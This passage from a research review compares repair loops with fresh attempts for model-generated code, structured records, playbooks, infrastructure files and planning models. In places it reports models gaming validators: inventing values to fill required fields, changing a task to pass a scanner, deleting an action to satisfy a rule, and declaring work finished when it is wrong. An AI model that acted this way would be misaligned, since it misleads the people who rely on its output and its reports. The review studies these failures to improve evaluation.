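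Fresh attempts solved a net 18 more pairs than the failed program alone, with 25 pairs solved only by fresh attempts and 7 only by the failed program. Adding the failed tests to the program also gained a net 18 pairs, which closed the gap. As a placebo, the generic-advice prompt had the same program, layout and number of bullet points as the prompt with failed tests, but no facts about the task. The real test results beat it by 15 pairs, so their benefit did not come merely from extra text in a familiar format.

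Fresh attempts and attempts given the program with its failed tests each solved 26 pairs, but only six of those pairs were the same. The two methods may suit different tasks, although two runs of fresh attempts would also have solved somewhat different pairs by chance.

These results apply to very small models, short Python functions and tasks on which eight attempts had already failed. The budget limited the number of programs generated but not the length of the prompts, which averaged about 1,290 characters with the failed program alone and 406 for a fresh attempt. The harm could therefore come from the failed program's content, the extra length or both.

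The benefit of real test results is also less certain than the main figures suggest. In a separate sample of 60 pairs, the model solved three only with the placebo and one only with the real results, though the sample was too small to overturn the main finding. İşcan then ran a follow-up on 69 pairs in which the best earlier program had passed at least a third of the public tests, because an exploratory analysis had suggested that feedback worked best on such pairs. When given the program and its failed tests, the model solved six more pairs than with fresh attempts, a difference that could easily be chance, and one more than with the placebo. A more detailed message describing the program's actual output also led to only one more solved pair than its own placebo.

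Verma found no measurable benefit from test results either. Showing the model the failing input, the expected value and the observed value alongside its failed program, instead of just saying the program was wrong, changed the success rate by 0, 2.6 and 0.8 points for models with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters. None of these differences was statistically significant. Verma's result may differ from İşcan's main result because of the choice of tasks, since Verma retried every task after a single failure. Both experiments found that showing a model its failed program alone does harm.

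### Why a failed program can hold a model back

Verma's explanation is anchoring. When the prompt includes a model's earlier program, the model tends to make small edits to it, even when the whole approach is wrong. Between 33% and 68% of these retries were nearly identical to the previous program, compared with 2% to 14% of fresh attempts.

A longer prompt could also have distracted the model. To test this, Verma added two solved programs from other tasks to the prompt, and accuracy did not measurably change. This suggests that the problem was the model's own failed program. Asking the model to explain the failure before rewriting the code somewhat reduced its anchoring on that program, but this used 2.5 to 5.5 times as many output tokens as fresh attempts and at best tied with them.

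The penalty depended on how good the first drafts were. Among six configurations from two model families, the weakest model solved 20% of tasks at the first attempt and lost 13.8 points by working from its failed programs, while the strongest solved 71% and lost 1.9 points. Staying close to a draft does less harm when the draft is nearly right, so repair should hurt a stronger model less.

### Results for larger models

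*How Many Tries Does It Take?* (Arimbur, 2026) compared repair with fresh attempts on four larger models, allowing five attempts per problem. The table shows its HumanEval results beside Verma's MBPP+ results, for which the limit was eight retries.

| Model | Benchmark | Repair with error message | Fresh attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder 1.5B | MBPP+ | 68.8% | 74.9% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 3B | MBPP+ | 73.5% | 77.8% |
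| Qwen2.5-Coder 7B | MBPP+ | 81.0% | 82.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | HumanEval | 76.8% | 79.9% |
| Qwen3 32B | HumanEval | 92.7% | 92.7% |
| Llama 4 Scout | HumanEval | 89.6% | 86.0% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | HumanEval | 93.3% | 90.9% |

Fresh attempts work better than repair with the small models, while repair works as well or slightly better with the larger ones. Llama 3.3 70B failed only 28 of the 164 problems on its first attempt, and repair solved only four more problems than fresh attempts did.

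The two methods also differed in more than the error message, because Arimbur ran repair with the randomness setting at zero and fresh attempts with it at 0.8. The error messages came from the same tests that decided success, so a repaired program could fit those tests without being right in general. Arimbur reports that repair used 11% to 54% fewer tokens, but repair stopped as soon as a program passed, while the other method drew five programs for every problem even though it could have stopped early too.

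There appear to be no equal-budget tests of the strongest models of 2026. The closest results are Arimbur's for two 2025 Google models, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Repair raised Flash's HumanEval score from 86.6% to 96.3% and Pro's from 73.2% to 90.2%, but Arimbur's budget did not cover fresh attempts with these models. Some of Pro's first answers failed because its reasoning text interfered with extracting the code, so part of its gain may have come from cleaner formatting. Verma cites work on frontier models in which forbidding them to run their code at all reduced performance only slightly.

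The trend in the table suggests that with today's best models, repair should do about as well as a fresh attempt, but not that it will do much better. HumanEval is poorly suited to comparing the two methods because strong models fail too few of its problems. An experiment would need harder tasks, with success judged by tests that neither method can see.

### What a useful message contains

An error message can help a great deal when it supplies information the model lacked, as it did in Ray and Goyal's text-game experiment. The results cover two models and four versions of the feedback on the same 50 games. Each game was a two-step quest in a three-room world, and the model could submit up to four plans.

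| Feedback after a failed plan | Qwen2.5-Coder 14B: games won | Llama 3.1 8B: games won |
|---|---|---|
| Original error message | 14 | 8 |
| Location and rejected command | 18 | 9 |
| Location, rejected command and acceptable commands, in prose | 35 | 29 |
| The same information as JSON | 36 | 29 |

For both models, most of the gain came from the list of acceptable commands. The format hardly affected the number of wins, though the JSON version needed somewhat fewer calls. In a smaller test on 15 games, raising the limit from four calls to eight did not increase either model's wins with the original message. With the full feedback, it increased Llama's wins from 9 to 11 and Qwen's from 11 to 12.

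Ray and Goyal did not test fresh attempts, so their result concerns the design of messages and does not show whether repair beats starting again. The games may also make the full feedback look more useful than it would be elsewhere, because when a quest takes two steps, a list of 12 acceptable commands can easily contain the winning one. In one game the list included "take spork from type 4 chest", and the next plan won by using it. The closest equivalent for a data record is a field restricted to fixed options, where a schema checker can list every permitted value but cannot determine which one is true.

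Dai, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *FeedbackEval*, compared messages for program code. Five models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and DeepSeek-R1, each had one chance to repair 572 faulty programs. The tasks came from HumanEval, from larger software projects and from real bug reports. The average success rates were:

| Message | Programs repaired |
|---|---|
| Test results, code-analysis warnings, a bare notice and an informed review, combined | 63.6% |
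| Review from a model that had the correct solution | 62.9% |
| Test results | 57.9% |
| Bare notice that the code is wrong | 53.1% |
| Warnings from a code-analysis tool | 49.2% |
| Review from a model without the correct solution | 48.8% |

Giving the model test results worked better than the bare notice here, by 4.8 points, which suggests that larger models use test results better than Verma's small models did. The informed review is closer to an upper limit than to a practical option, because it requires already having the correct solution, which makes the repair unnecessary.

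Warnings from code-analysis tools and reviews from a model without the solution both did worse than simply reporting that the code was wrong. Code-analysis tools flag unused variables and style issues as well as real faults, and the extra warnings can draw the repair away from the cause. In one example, a program crashed because it passed too many arguments to a function. The tool warned about unused arguments, and the resulting repair didn't fix the crash. The model's reviews often contained mistakes, as did GPT-4's explanations in the experiment by Olausson and colleagues. Developers who add an explanation step to a repair loop should therefore check whether the explanations are accurate enough to be useful.

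The success of a repair also depends on the type of error. In Arimbur's HumanEval runs, models repaired about 77% of errors caused by an undefined name, 66% of syntax errors and 45% of cases where the program ran but gave a wrong result. A message that identifies an undefined name almost gives the correction, while a report of a wrong result does not. Arimbur suggests fresh attempts as an alternative when most errors are wrong results. Asking models to reason step by step about the error also helped, more so for Llama 3.3 70B than for the 8B model, though scores varied between runs.

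### Repeated rounds and broken corrections

Most of the benefit of repair comes from the first few rounds. On the real bug reports in *FeedbackEval*, Claude 3.5 with test results had repaired 59.4% of the programs after one round, 66.3% after two and 68.6% after three. In Arimbur's experiments, the first two repairs produced 76% to 95% of the gain from four. Fresh attempts also have diminishing returns, so a flattening curve alone does not show that the error messages have stopped helping.

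These scores count a task as solved once any version passes, so they miss later regressions. Gao, Yang and Yang (2026), in *Looping Is Not Reliability*, looked for regressions by making Qwen2.5-7B revise 30 faulty HumanEval programs three times each, even if an earlier version was already correct. With up-to-date test results in the prompt, 82.0% of programs were correct after the first revision, 67.3% after the second and 69.3% after the third. The share that had been correct at some point rose from 82.0% to 85.3% over the same revisions. In 16% of runs, the model produced a correct program but ended with an incorrect one.

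These figures matter mainly for agents, programs that let a model choose its own next action, such as editing a file or running a test. An ordinary loop stops when the tests pass, but an agent may keep editing after a correct version because nothing makes it stop. More revisions did not lower accuracy under every condition. When the prompt gave only pass or fail, accuracy was 70.0% after the first and second revisions and 72.0% after the third.

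Test results can also go out of date. If a model changes a program and then works from the results for the old version, it may "fix" a fault that no longer exists. Gao and colleagues tested this on 27 tasks for which they had both a wrong and a correct program. They gave the model each correct program five times under each condition, for 135 trials per condition, and the prompt allowed the model to return the program unchanged.

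| Evidence supplied with a correct program | Programs broken by the 7B model, out of 135 | Programs broken by the 14B model, out of 135 |
|---|---|---|
| Current test results in detail | 5 | 4 |
| Current result, pass or fail only | 0 | 4 |
| No test results | 0 | 10 |
| Neutral text of matching length | 2 | 17 |
| Detailed results from the earlier, wrong program | 12 | 34 |

One task was to encode text by shifting each letter four places through the alphabet. An earlier program had shifted letters by 12, and a repair had corrected this. When the 7B model then received the test results from before the repair, it changed the shift back to 12 in all five trials. The inputs and expected outputs in those results were still correct, but the results no longer described what the program did.

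The 14B model broke 34 programs when given old results and 4 when given current ones, a difference too large to put down to chance. Out-of-date content explains only part of this difference, since the model also broke 17 programs when given neutral text. The difference between old results and neutral text was not significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

The 14B model repaired 126 of 135 wrong programs with no test results and 120 with detailed current results. On these short tasks, it could usually find the fault without help, and current results were mainly useful for keeping it from breaking programs that were already correct.

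A loop can prevent mismatches between programs and test results by storing a hash, a short code computed from the program's exact text, with each set of results. If the current program has a different hash, the software reruns the tests before asking for a repair.

### When to stop

Gao and colleagues applied several stopping rules to the same 900 recorded runs. Under each rule, the loop accepted the first version that met the rule's condition, or rejected the run if none had after three revisions. A further set of hidden tests helped determine which accepted programs were correct.

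| Condition for stopping | Runs accepted | Wrong share of accepted programs | Runs ending in a correct accepted program |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model declares that it has finished | 99.8% | 29.5% | 70.3% |
| The model declares that it has finished, and the visible tests pass | 79.7% | 2.4% | 77.8% |
| A separate 14B model approves | 79.4% | 4.6% | 75.8% |
| A second set of tests passes | 78.8% | 0% | 78.8% |

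Relying on the model's own declaration was the worst choice by both measures of correctness. Another revision would have fixed some of the wrong programs it accepted, so adding tests produced more correct programs and fewer wrong ones. The zero error rate for the second set of tests is weaker evidence than it looks, because those tests came from the same collection as the hidden ones, and because with only 30 tasks the data are compatible with a true error rate of up to 9.5%.

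Stopping rules can also protect earlier work by keeping the last version that passed. Gao and colleagues tested this in new runs with a guarded loop, where a change took effect only if it passed the second set of tests. Of 135 programs that started correct, the ordinary loop damaged 13 and the guarded loop damaged none. Of 135 that started wrong, the ordinary loop repaired 100 and the guarded loop 93, presumably because the guard discarded some partial repairs that could have led to complete ones. Across both groups, the guard reduced the number of correct accepted programs from 219 to 211 of 270, and the result missed the criterion Gao and colleagues had set in advance for showing that the guard did not do too much harm.

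Tests of a similar guard on 24 bugs from real software projects didn't settle whether it was worthwhile, because all four models finished too few tasks. The first model submitted four wrong solutions and one correct one in 144 runs without the guard, and completed no tasks with it.

Where the validator makes mistakes in both directions, as a model acting as judge does, the decision depends on how likely a repair is to do harm. The rule that Wu and colleagues propose keeps an estimate, b, of the probability that the current output is correct, and updates it after each round of verdicts. With r and d as the chances that a repair fixes a wrong output and breaks a correct one, another repair is worthwhile only if:

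```
(1 - b)r > bd
```

This is the same as b < r/(r + d), where r/(r + d) is the level at which compulsory repair settles. Suppose b starts at 70%, and the validator accepts 90% of correct outputs and 30% of wrong ones. One rejection lowers b to 25%. If repair fixes half of wrong outputs and breaks a tenth of correct ones, the threshold is 83% and the loop should continue. If repair fixes 5% and breaks 30%, the threshold is 14%. Because b is above that, the loop should stop repairing even though the validator has just rejected the output, and a fresh attempt or an expert would be better.

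In the stress test on school mathematics problems, this rule's final accuracy was 60.6 percentage points higher than that of five compulsory repairs, and it made 0.72 repairs on average. The rule needs estimates of r and d, which Wu and colleagues obtained from up to 300 labelled examples of outputs before and after repair. These estimates become unreliable if the validator barely distinguishes correct outputs from incorrect ones. In that case, their fallback keeps the current output unless a new one receives clearly better verdicts.

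A system can end an unproductive loop without such estimates by checking for simpler signs. *CUDABeaver* (2026), a benchmark for debugging programs that run on Nvidia's graphics chips, ends the loop early on any of four signs of stagnation, including a repeated program and a lack of progress. But slow progress can look like no progress. In Arimbur's experiments, Llama 3.1 8B gave wrong results on one problem three times in a row and then solved it. On another problem, Llama 4 Maverick's programs first gave a wrong result, then had an undefined name, then gave wrong results again, and finally ran out of time.

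A loop can also combine the two methods by making a few repairs and then starting again. *The Debugging Decay Index* (2025) tested 18 models on HumanEval and found that the effectiveness of repair typically fell exponentially over successive rounds. Discarding the failed program at a point calculated from this decline improved final accuracy without additional computing. İşcan's results with small models fit that pattern. When the models received the failed program and its test results, 17 of their 26 successes came in the first two rounds, whereas 18 of the 26 successes from fresh attempts came in the last two.

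## Before-and-after measurements on data formats and configuration files

Studies of data formats and configuration files often use a simpler design than an equal-budget experiment. They count the errors in a model's first outputs, run the correction loop, and count again. Some also compare the final outputs with reference versions that people made by hand, because an error count does not measure whether the content is right.

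This design shows how many errors the loop removed, but not why, or whether the same number of fresh attempts would have done as well. If the two counts come from separate runs, chance differences between them can also be mistaken for the effect of repair. *How far do on-premises open LLMs get on Text-to-SQL?* (2026) measured this problem for database queries. Qwen2.5-Coder-7B scored 3.91 percentage points higher in a run with repair than in a run without it, but comparing each query before and after repair within a single run gave a gain of only 2.28 points. The other 1.63 points came from queries that the loop never repaired but that the model happened to write differently in the two runs.

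### Incident-response playbooks

The invented break-in procedure is a small version of the "playbooks" that security teams keep, which list the steps to take in each kind of incident. Teams often write these as ordinary documents or in one vendor's format. CACAO, short for Collaborative Automated Course of Action Operations, is a standard for storing playbooks as JSON so that different security products can share and run them. A CACAO workflow can contain actions, conditions, loops and parallel branches, with labelled connections from each step to the next.

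In *From Legacy to Standard*, Akbari Gurabi, Nitz and colleagues (2025) used GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and Llama 3.1 8B to convert 40 playbooks from three vendors to CACAO. The playbooks were already structured files, which are probably easier to convert than free text. For ten of them, the researchers also wrote a CACAO version by hand as a reference.

Much of the improvement came before any repair. Putting excerpts from the CACAO specification in the prompt cut the two OpenAI models' syntax errors by about 83%. Asking for a whole playbook at once, instead of splitting the work into four smaller tasks, tripled the average number of errors.

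In the repair test, the prompt contained the original playbook, the model's previous version and the validator's error messages. After up to five rounds of repair, syntax errors fell to nearly zero for GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini. Llama 3.1 8B also improved considerably, but more of its errors remained. The researchers did not compare these repair rounds with five fresh attempts.

To check whether the workflows were right, they used graph edit distance. This treats each workflow as a graph, with steps as points and connections as lines, and counts the fewest additions, deletions and substitutions that turn one graph into the other. Dividing by the combined size of the two graphs gives a score from 0, for identical workflows, to 1:

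```
normalised distance = edits / (steps + connections in both workflows)
```

GPT-4o's average distance was about 0.15, the best of the three models. In the invented example, the correct procedure has seven steps and six connections, including the start and end steps that CACAO adds, and the version without the evidence step has six and five, for a total of 24. Turning the correct version into the faulty one means deleting the step and its two connections, then adding one connection to close the gap. These four edits give a distance of 4/24, or 0.17. GPT-4o's average is therefore roughly equivalent to one missing step in a playbook this short, and the same score means more edits in a longer one.

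An appendix compares the playbooks' meaning before and after repair. The graph distance stayed about the same, so repair neither damaged nor corrected the workflows. Descriptive fields, such as the playbook's name and type, moved further from the references. The largest drops in accuracy were around 20% for Llama, 19% for GPT-4o and 15% for GPT-4o-mini, each with a different prompt. Akbari Gurabi and colleagues consider these losses minor compared with the syntax errors removed. Their view is reasonable for a slightly reworded description, but less so for a wrong playbook type, which could affect when a security team uses the playbook.

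These scores are also poor at detecting invented content. For fields with a fixed vocabulary, the researchers measured recall, the share of correct values that the model included, so a model that listed every permitted value would score 100%. For text fields, their formula gives zero whenever either version is empty, so correctly leaving a field blank scores no better than making something up.

### Faulty schemas and fields left out of the check

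The official CACAO schemas disagreed in places with the written standard, so the researchers had to patch them before counting errors. Without a patch, a correction loop may try to fix output that was already right. Someone who knows the standard needs to check the schema before anyone relies on it.

The "nearly zero errors" result is for the patched schemas, which also ignored fields that the system did not extract. These included the commands to run, the agents that run them and the targets they act on. A playbook could therefore pass the check without containing everything that software needs to execute it. Akbari Gurabi and colleagues describe a future process in which validated playbooks go directly into security software, ready to run, but acknowledge that people currently have to complete them by hand.

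They also warn that pressure to complete every field could lead a model to invent information where null would be correct. They did not count how often this happened, but Usman's experiments with required fields show that it can. A repair loop may increase the risk, because the validator reports a missing required field in every round until the model fills it in.

The system includes an optional step in which a security analyst reads the error log and adds corrections in plain language. The paper reports no results for this step, so its published figures measure the models and the validator without an expert.

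### Clinical records

In *Closed-Loop Validation-Repair for Healthcare Interoperability*, Shen (2026) tested whether models could write medical decisions in a form that hospital software accepts. Three small models each received 320 constructed cases from ten specialties. The schema required diagnosis and billing codes to match set patterns, and dosing frequencies and units to come from fixed lists. Each record could be repaired up to three times.

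| Model | Valid at first, out of 320 | Valid after repair | Unresolved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 293 | 318 | 2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 275 | 315 | 5 |
| Gemma2 9B | 286 | 317 | 3 |

Overall, compliance rose from 89.0% to 99.0%, with ten records unresolved. The first repair fixed most failures, the second fixed some more, and the third fixed none. No record went from valid to invalid, because the loop stops at the first valid output.

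Nearly all the errors were in notation. Models wrote "BD" for twice a day, an abbreviation common outside the United States, where the schema required "BID". They also wrote "CPT_74140" where the billing code was "74140". A short program could correct many such errors without another call to the model. Shen suggests combining fixed rules with model repair as future work, but did not test the combination or compare repair with fresh attempts.

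The study measured only format and did not check whether the diagnoses and treatments were right. The validator would have accepted a nonexistent code if it was correctly formatted.

The schema requires the fields for allergy checking and drug-interaction screening to be "true", which could make a record less accurate. A record stating that nobody has checked the patient's allergies would fail validation, and the easiest repair is to change the field to "true" without checking them. Shen did not examine whether these fields were accurate.

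The other rule allows only five dosage units: mg, ml, g, mcg and "units". One of the unresolved records used mg/kg/hour, which gives a dose by body weight and time. Shortening this to "mg" would pass the validator but change the dose. Leaving the record unresolved was safer, provided a person then reviewed it. Shen proposes such a review but did not test it.

### Blocking invalid text as the model writes

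Another way to deal with syntax errors is to prevent them. At each step, a language model gives every token in its vocabulary a score. In grammar-constrained generation, a separate program finds the tokens that would break the schema and removes them before the software chooses the next one:

```
repeat:
    allowed = tokens that can still lead to a valid record
    scores  = model(prompt + text so far)
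    token   = choose by score, from allowed tokens only
    add token to text
until the record is complete
```

In the invented example, after the field name `time_limit_minutes`, the program would allow a number but not the words "half an hour".

Unlike repair, constrained generation usually needs only one call to the model, but it does extra work at every token. *JSONSchemaBench* (Geng, Cooper and colleagues, 2025) compared several tools on about 9,500 real schemas. For one group of schemas, Llama 3.1 8B took 15.4 milliseconds per token without constraints. With the tool Outlines, it took 30.3 milliseconds per token, plus about 3.5 seconds to prepare each schema. With Guidance, it took only 6.4 milliseconds per token, because Guidance fills in text that the schema already determines instead of having the model generate it. *Constrained Decoding Eliminates Structural Failures in Small LLMs*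 (Chavan, 2026) measured a slowdown of less than 4% with a third tool, XGrammar.

Coverage is a bigger problem because many tools support only part of the JSON Schema language. The table gives the share of schemas for which Geng and colleagues obtained a valid record. OpenAI's feature ran on the company's own model, so its figures are not directly comparable with the others.

| Schemas | Llama 3.2 1B, no constraints | Llama 3.2 1B with Guidance | OpenAI's feature |
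|---|---|---|---|
| Function calls | 90% | 96% | 89% |
| GitHub, easy | 65% | 86% | 29% |
| GitHub, medium | 38% | 69% | 12% |
| GitHub, hard | 13% | 41% | 9% |

OpenAI's feature rejected most of the harder schemas but was reliable on those it accepted. XGrammar accepted more schemas but did not enforce every rule. It allowed at least one invalid record in 38 of the 45 categories of schema features in an official test suite.

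These results are from January 2025, but *DConstrain* (2026) reports that its own tool still failed on 13.7% of cases in the same benchmark because it did not support some schema features. It is also worth running an ordinary schema checker on the output, because it works on finished text and can apply rules that are hard to enforce one token at a time.

Constraints do not necessarily make answers worse. On school mathematics problems, Geng and colleagues measured 80.1% accuracy without constraints and 81.6% to 83.8% with them, using a record with a reasoning field before the answer. *Constrained Decoding* (2026) recommends letting the model reason freely and constraining only its final output, which added fewer than 15 tokens in its experiments.

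Valid records can still be wrong or incomplete. Chavan tested five small models on 14 tasks, and constrained generation made every record valid. It also corrected some values, such as prices written as text instead of numbers. But one task required both a web search and an email, and the smallest model requested only the search, with or without constraints. This passed validation because the schema allowed a list with one request. Another model included both requests under constraints, but the body of its email was "1. 2. 3. 4. 5." The output received full marks because the scoring checked only that the field was present.

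In *ScrapeGraphAI-100k*, Brach, Vinciguerra and colleagues (2026) measured how often valid records contain wrong values. Three of the researchers compared 100 records extracted by GPT-5-nano with the original web pages. All 100 satisfied their schemas, but the researchers changed 272 of the 858 values, or 31.7%. They also removed 44 values and added 23 that were missing. Because they edited the model's drafts instead of starting from the pages, they may have overlooked some omissions.

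Accuracy also depends on the type of source. In *The Structured Output Benchmark* (2026), nearly all the models could produce valid JSON, but the best value accuracy was 83.0% for text, 67.2% for images and 23.7% for audio.

### Valid circuits that are wrong

A circuit description can follow its schema and still contain errors. Hedayati Pirouzan (2026), in *Validation and Simulation Catch Different Errors*, had GPT-4o-mini describe 150 circuits as structured records. One program checked the connections and another simulated the circuit. Thirty-three circuits failed at least one of these checks, but only three had broken the schema. Constrained generation could have prevented those three invalid records, but it would not necessarily have produced the right circuits.

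A circuit can also run in the simulator and give a wrong answer. In a simple circuit that should have produced 2.50 volts, leaving one end of a resistor unconnected changed the result to 5.00 volts. The simulator gave no warning, but the connection checker found the fault.

Hedayati Pirouzan saved 45 of the circuits both before and after repair, so chance differences between runs do not affect the comparison. The repair prompts described only faults that the connection checker found.

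| Check | Passed before repair, out of 45 | Passed after repair |
|---|---|---|
| Connections | 18 | 38 |
| Simulation runs | 35 | 41 |
| Requested components are present | 30 | 32 |

Repair mainly fixed what the error messages described. In one case, the model added a resistor to fix a loose connection, and the simulator then rejected the circuit, which had run before the change. The benefit also depends on the model, since a stronger one needed repair for only 3 of the 150 circuits, compared with 67 for GPT-4o-mini.

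### Infrastructure code

Infrastructure code describes the servers, networks and permissions that a cloud provider should set up. Zhang, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Deployability-Centric Infrastructure-as-Code Generation*, tested six models on 153 tasks that involved writing this code for Amazon's cloud service. Their loop checked each file's format, then its schema, and then tried to deploy it in a test account. The average share of files that deployed rose from 24.6% at the first attempt to 74.8% within 15 attempts.

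A file could deploy without doing what the user wanted. An expert listed the components and settings that each request called for in a random sample of 51 tasks. Of the final files, 58.8% had all the components, 40.5% had all the settings and 25.2% had both. Zhang and colleagues did not score the first drafts this way, so their figures cannot show whether repair brought the files closer to the request or further from it. The models, which included GPT-4o and Claude 3.7, are also old.

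The most common error was a missing value, often for something the request had not specified, such as an email address for notifications. Models sometimes filled these gaps with arbitrary defaults. Amazon's service rejected some defaults because they referred to things that did not exist, but it would presumably accept a made-up email address in the correct format.

Corrected errors also tended to return when the repair prompt contained only the latest version and its error message. In a test with Claude 3.5, including the whole history of attempts reduced the average number of rounds from 5.41 to 4.55.

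Adding a human engineer's instructions to the loop brought every model above 90% deployment within 25 attempts. However, the engineer could consult a working solution, and some instructions gave the exact line to add. The result shows that the models could follow precise corrections, but not how well an engineer would do without the solution.

*IaC-Guard-V* (Chauhan, 2026) tested newer models, including Claude Opus 4.6, on 70 files with known security faults. A repair counted as successful if the file was valid, a security scanner no longer reported the fault, and the scanner found no new kinds of fault. Every model always produced valid files, but only 32% to 50% of single attempts succeeded. With up to two further attempts guided by the scanner's findings, the success rate rose to between 68% and 92%.

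In one case, the task was to encrypt a server's disk. Claude Sonnet 4.6 instead removed the server's public internet address, which looks like a security improvement but leaves the disk unencrypted. The scanner still flagged the original fault, and the model fixed it on the second attempt.

The comparison favours the loop because it allowed up to three attempts, while the other methods had one. The same scanner was used to provide feedback and score the results, so the scores do not show whether the repaired systems still worked as intended. A model could apparently pass by deleting the faulty component from a file that describes several, since none of the three conditions requires that component to remain. Chauhan recorded the size of each change but did not use it to reject repairs.

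### Database queries

A database query can run without errors and still return the wrong data. In the on-premises study, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B still had 672 wrong queries after repair, and 640 of them ran normally. The repair loop relied on the database's error messages, which those 640 queries did not produce.

*Querying an astronomical database using large language models* (2026) found the same pattern with Claude Opus 4.6. Repair fixed every execution error except timeouts and one reference to a nonexistent column. It did not fix errors that came from misreading the question or confusing two columns with similar names.

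## Before-and-after measurements on planning models, solver programs and proofs

To catch a wrong query that runs normally, a validator would need a formal statement of what the user wanted. Solvers, model checkers, proof checkers and program verifiers all work from such statements. Program verifiers try to prove that a program meets its specification on every possible input. When a check fails, many of these tools return a counterexample, a specific case that breaks the specification.

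### From counterexample to repair prompt

In this invented example, a language model describes the controls of a lift for a model checker. The lift starts out stopped with its door closed, and three actions are possible:

```
call:    if the lift is stopped  -> it starts moving
arrive:  if the lift is moving   -> it stops and the door opens
close:   if the door is open     -> the door closes
```

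An engineer has written one rule: the door must never be open while the lift is moving. The model checker explores every order of actions and finds one that breaks the rule. The repair prompt contains the description and this counterexample:

```
Rule broken: the door is never open while the lift is moving
start    stopped, door closed
call     moving,  door closed
arrive   stopped, door open
call     moving,  door open     <- breaks the rule
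Correct the description.
```

The last step shows that the fault occurs because `call` does not require a closed door. Adding that condition fixes the description. A test could have exposed the same fault only if someone had thought to call the lift before its door closed.

The language model could also satisfy the rule by deleting `call`, because the lift would then never move, whether its door was open or closed. To prevent this, the engineer needs a second rule, such as one requiring that some sequence of actions moves the lift.

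The systematic review *Formal Modeling in Software Engineering with LLMs* (Newcomb and Ochoa, 2026) describes several systems that use counterexamples this way. In one, PAT-Agent, many of the first descriptions compiled but broke some of the user's requirements, and counterexamples then guided small edits to the faulty parts. In a second study from the review, GPT-4o and another older model explained counterexamples in plain language, and many of the explanations were wrong. A loop that adds an explanation should therefore also keep the original counterexample in the prompt.

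### Programs for a logic solver

Answer-set programming describes a problem to a solver as a list of rules. The rules can have exceptions, as in "a bird flies unless there is evidence that it is a penguin". The solver searches for answer sets, which are collections of facts that satisfy all the rules.

Ishay and Lee (2026), in *LLMs as ASP Programmers*, tested five models on 1,000 problems, including logic puzzles, unusual Sudokus, planning tasks and questions about rules with exceptions. Each model wrote a program, a solver ran it, and the model used the solver's output to either approve the answer or revise the program, with up to ten revisions allowed.

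Average accuracy was 54.6% without revisions and 78.0% with them. When the models answered directly, without a solver, they averaged 51.3%.

| Model | Accuracy without revisions | Accuracy with revisions | Approved answers that were wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 83.7% | 93.9% | 50 of 989 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 65.1% | 86.9% | 86 of 982 |
| o4-mini | 36.6% | 82.3% | 119 of 958 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 56.3% | 81.9% | 130 of 938 |
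| DeepSeek V3 | 31.5% | 45.0% | 249 of 667 |

The models approved 4,534 answers in total, of which 634 (14%) were wrong. The solver can be sound for the program it receives, but here the language model checked whether that program described the right problem. The guarantee that Kambhampati and colleagues derive for loops with a sound outside checker therefore does not apply. The study also includes no comparison with fresh attempts at an equal budget.

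In one of the puzzles, the loop corrected an omission. The puzzle had six houses, each with one resident, and 25 clues about the residents' occupations, clothes and so on. The first program assigned every occupation to exactly one house, but had no rule that every house must have exactly one occupation. The solver reported no error, but in its answer the resident of house 1 was both a lawyer and an architect. After receiving this output, the model added the missing rules, and the next answer was correct.

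Many such errors survived. Ishay and Lee classified the faults in the final programs of the four stronger models on three sets of puzzles:

| Fault in the final program | Without revisions | With revisions |
|---|---|---|
| It did not compile | 360 | 18 |
| It ran out of time | 17 | 9 |
| It gave a wrong answer | 117 | 127 |
| It had no answer | 116 | 104 |

Nearly all the improvement is in the first row. Wrong answers and missing answers together fell only from 233 to 231, so their share of all faults rose from 38% to 90%. The loop probably did fix some of them, but getting a program to compile can also expose a logic mistake that adds to the count.

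Programs with no answer are especially hard to repair because the solver reports only that the rules conflict, not which ones. Ishay and Lee suggest adding a tool that finds a small group of conflicting rules. A wrong answer is more useful than no answer because the model can compare it with the puzzle, as it did with the lawyer who was also an architect.

The prompt also affected how many rules the models left out. On the hardest logic puzzles, 46 programs were missing rules when the prompt contained no guide to the language. A guide of 22,000 tokens reduced syntax errors but raised that number to 66. With a guide about one-eighth as long, syntax errors fell further and only 32 programs were missing rules. Ishay and Lee conclude that long documentation distracts models from the details of the problem, so a developer who adds a manual to fix syntax errors should also count missing rules.

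On questions about whether a conclusion holds in at least one answer set, three of the five models were less accurate with revisions than without, and DeepSeek V3's accuracy fell from 71.0% to 55.3%. The revision loop continued until the model approved the program, so a model could rewrite a program that was already correct.

### Planning models that parse but are wrong

Planning models usually consist of two files in the Planning Domain Definition Language (PDDL). The domain file lists the possible actions with their preconditions and effects. The problem file lists the objects, the starting situation and the goal. A planner searches for a sequence of actions that reaches the goal.

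In *Benchmarking LLM Pipelines for Natural Language to Automated Planning Models*, Tantakoun, Muise and Zhu had nine models write domain files for about 100 domains. The models could make up to three corrections, using error messages from a PDDL parser. The precondition score compares each file with a human-written reference and penalises both missing and extra preconditions.

| How the model wrote the file | Valid files before correction | Valid files after | Precondition score before | Precondition score after |
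|---|---|---|---|---|
| All at once | 32.4% | 87.0% | 23.1 | 57.1 |
| One action at a time | 64.9% | 93.3% | 48.4 | 64.1 |
| One part of an action at a time | 61.1% | 92.7% | 46.2 | 63.6 |

The large rise in precondition scores seems to come from having more valid files, because the scores appear to count every invalid file as zero. Dividing each score by the share of valid files gives a rough score per valid file, which fell from about 71 to 66 for files written all at once and from about 75 to 69 for the other two methods. One likely reason is that the files that needed correction described harder domains. The corrections may also have removed correct content. Tantakoun and colleagues note that the repair prompt included the faulty file and its error message but not the original description, which let corrected files drift from the description's meaning.

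Preconditions scored lower than effects throughout. Tantakoun and colleagues suggest that people tend to state what an action does and leave its conditions implicit. A description of a robot arm might say that it picks up a block, without adding that the arm must be empty first.

The files got worse when a second model reviewed each action against a checklist, which included looking for missing preconditions. With Gemini 2.5 Pro as reviewer, the share of valid files rose from 95% to 97%, but the precondition score fell from 65.9 to 55.2. Gemini proposed changes to 81% of the actions, and reviewers often recommended deleting necessary conditions.

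### Feedback about what a planning model means

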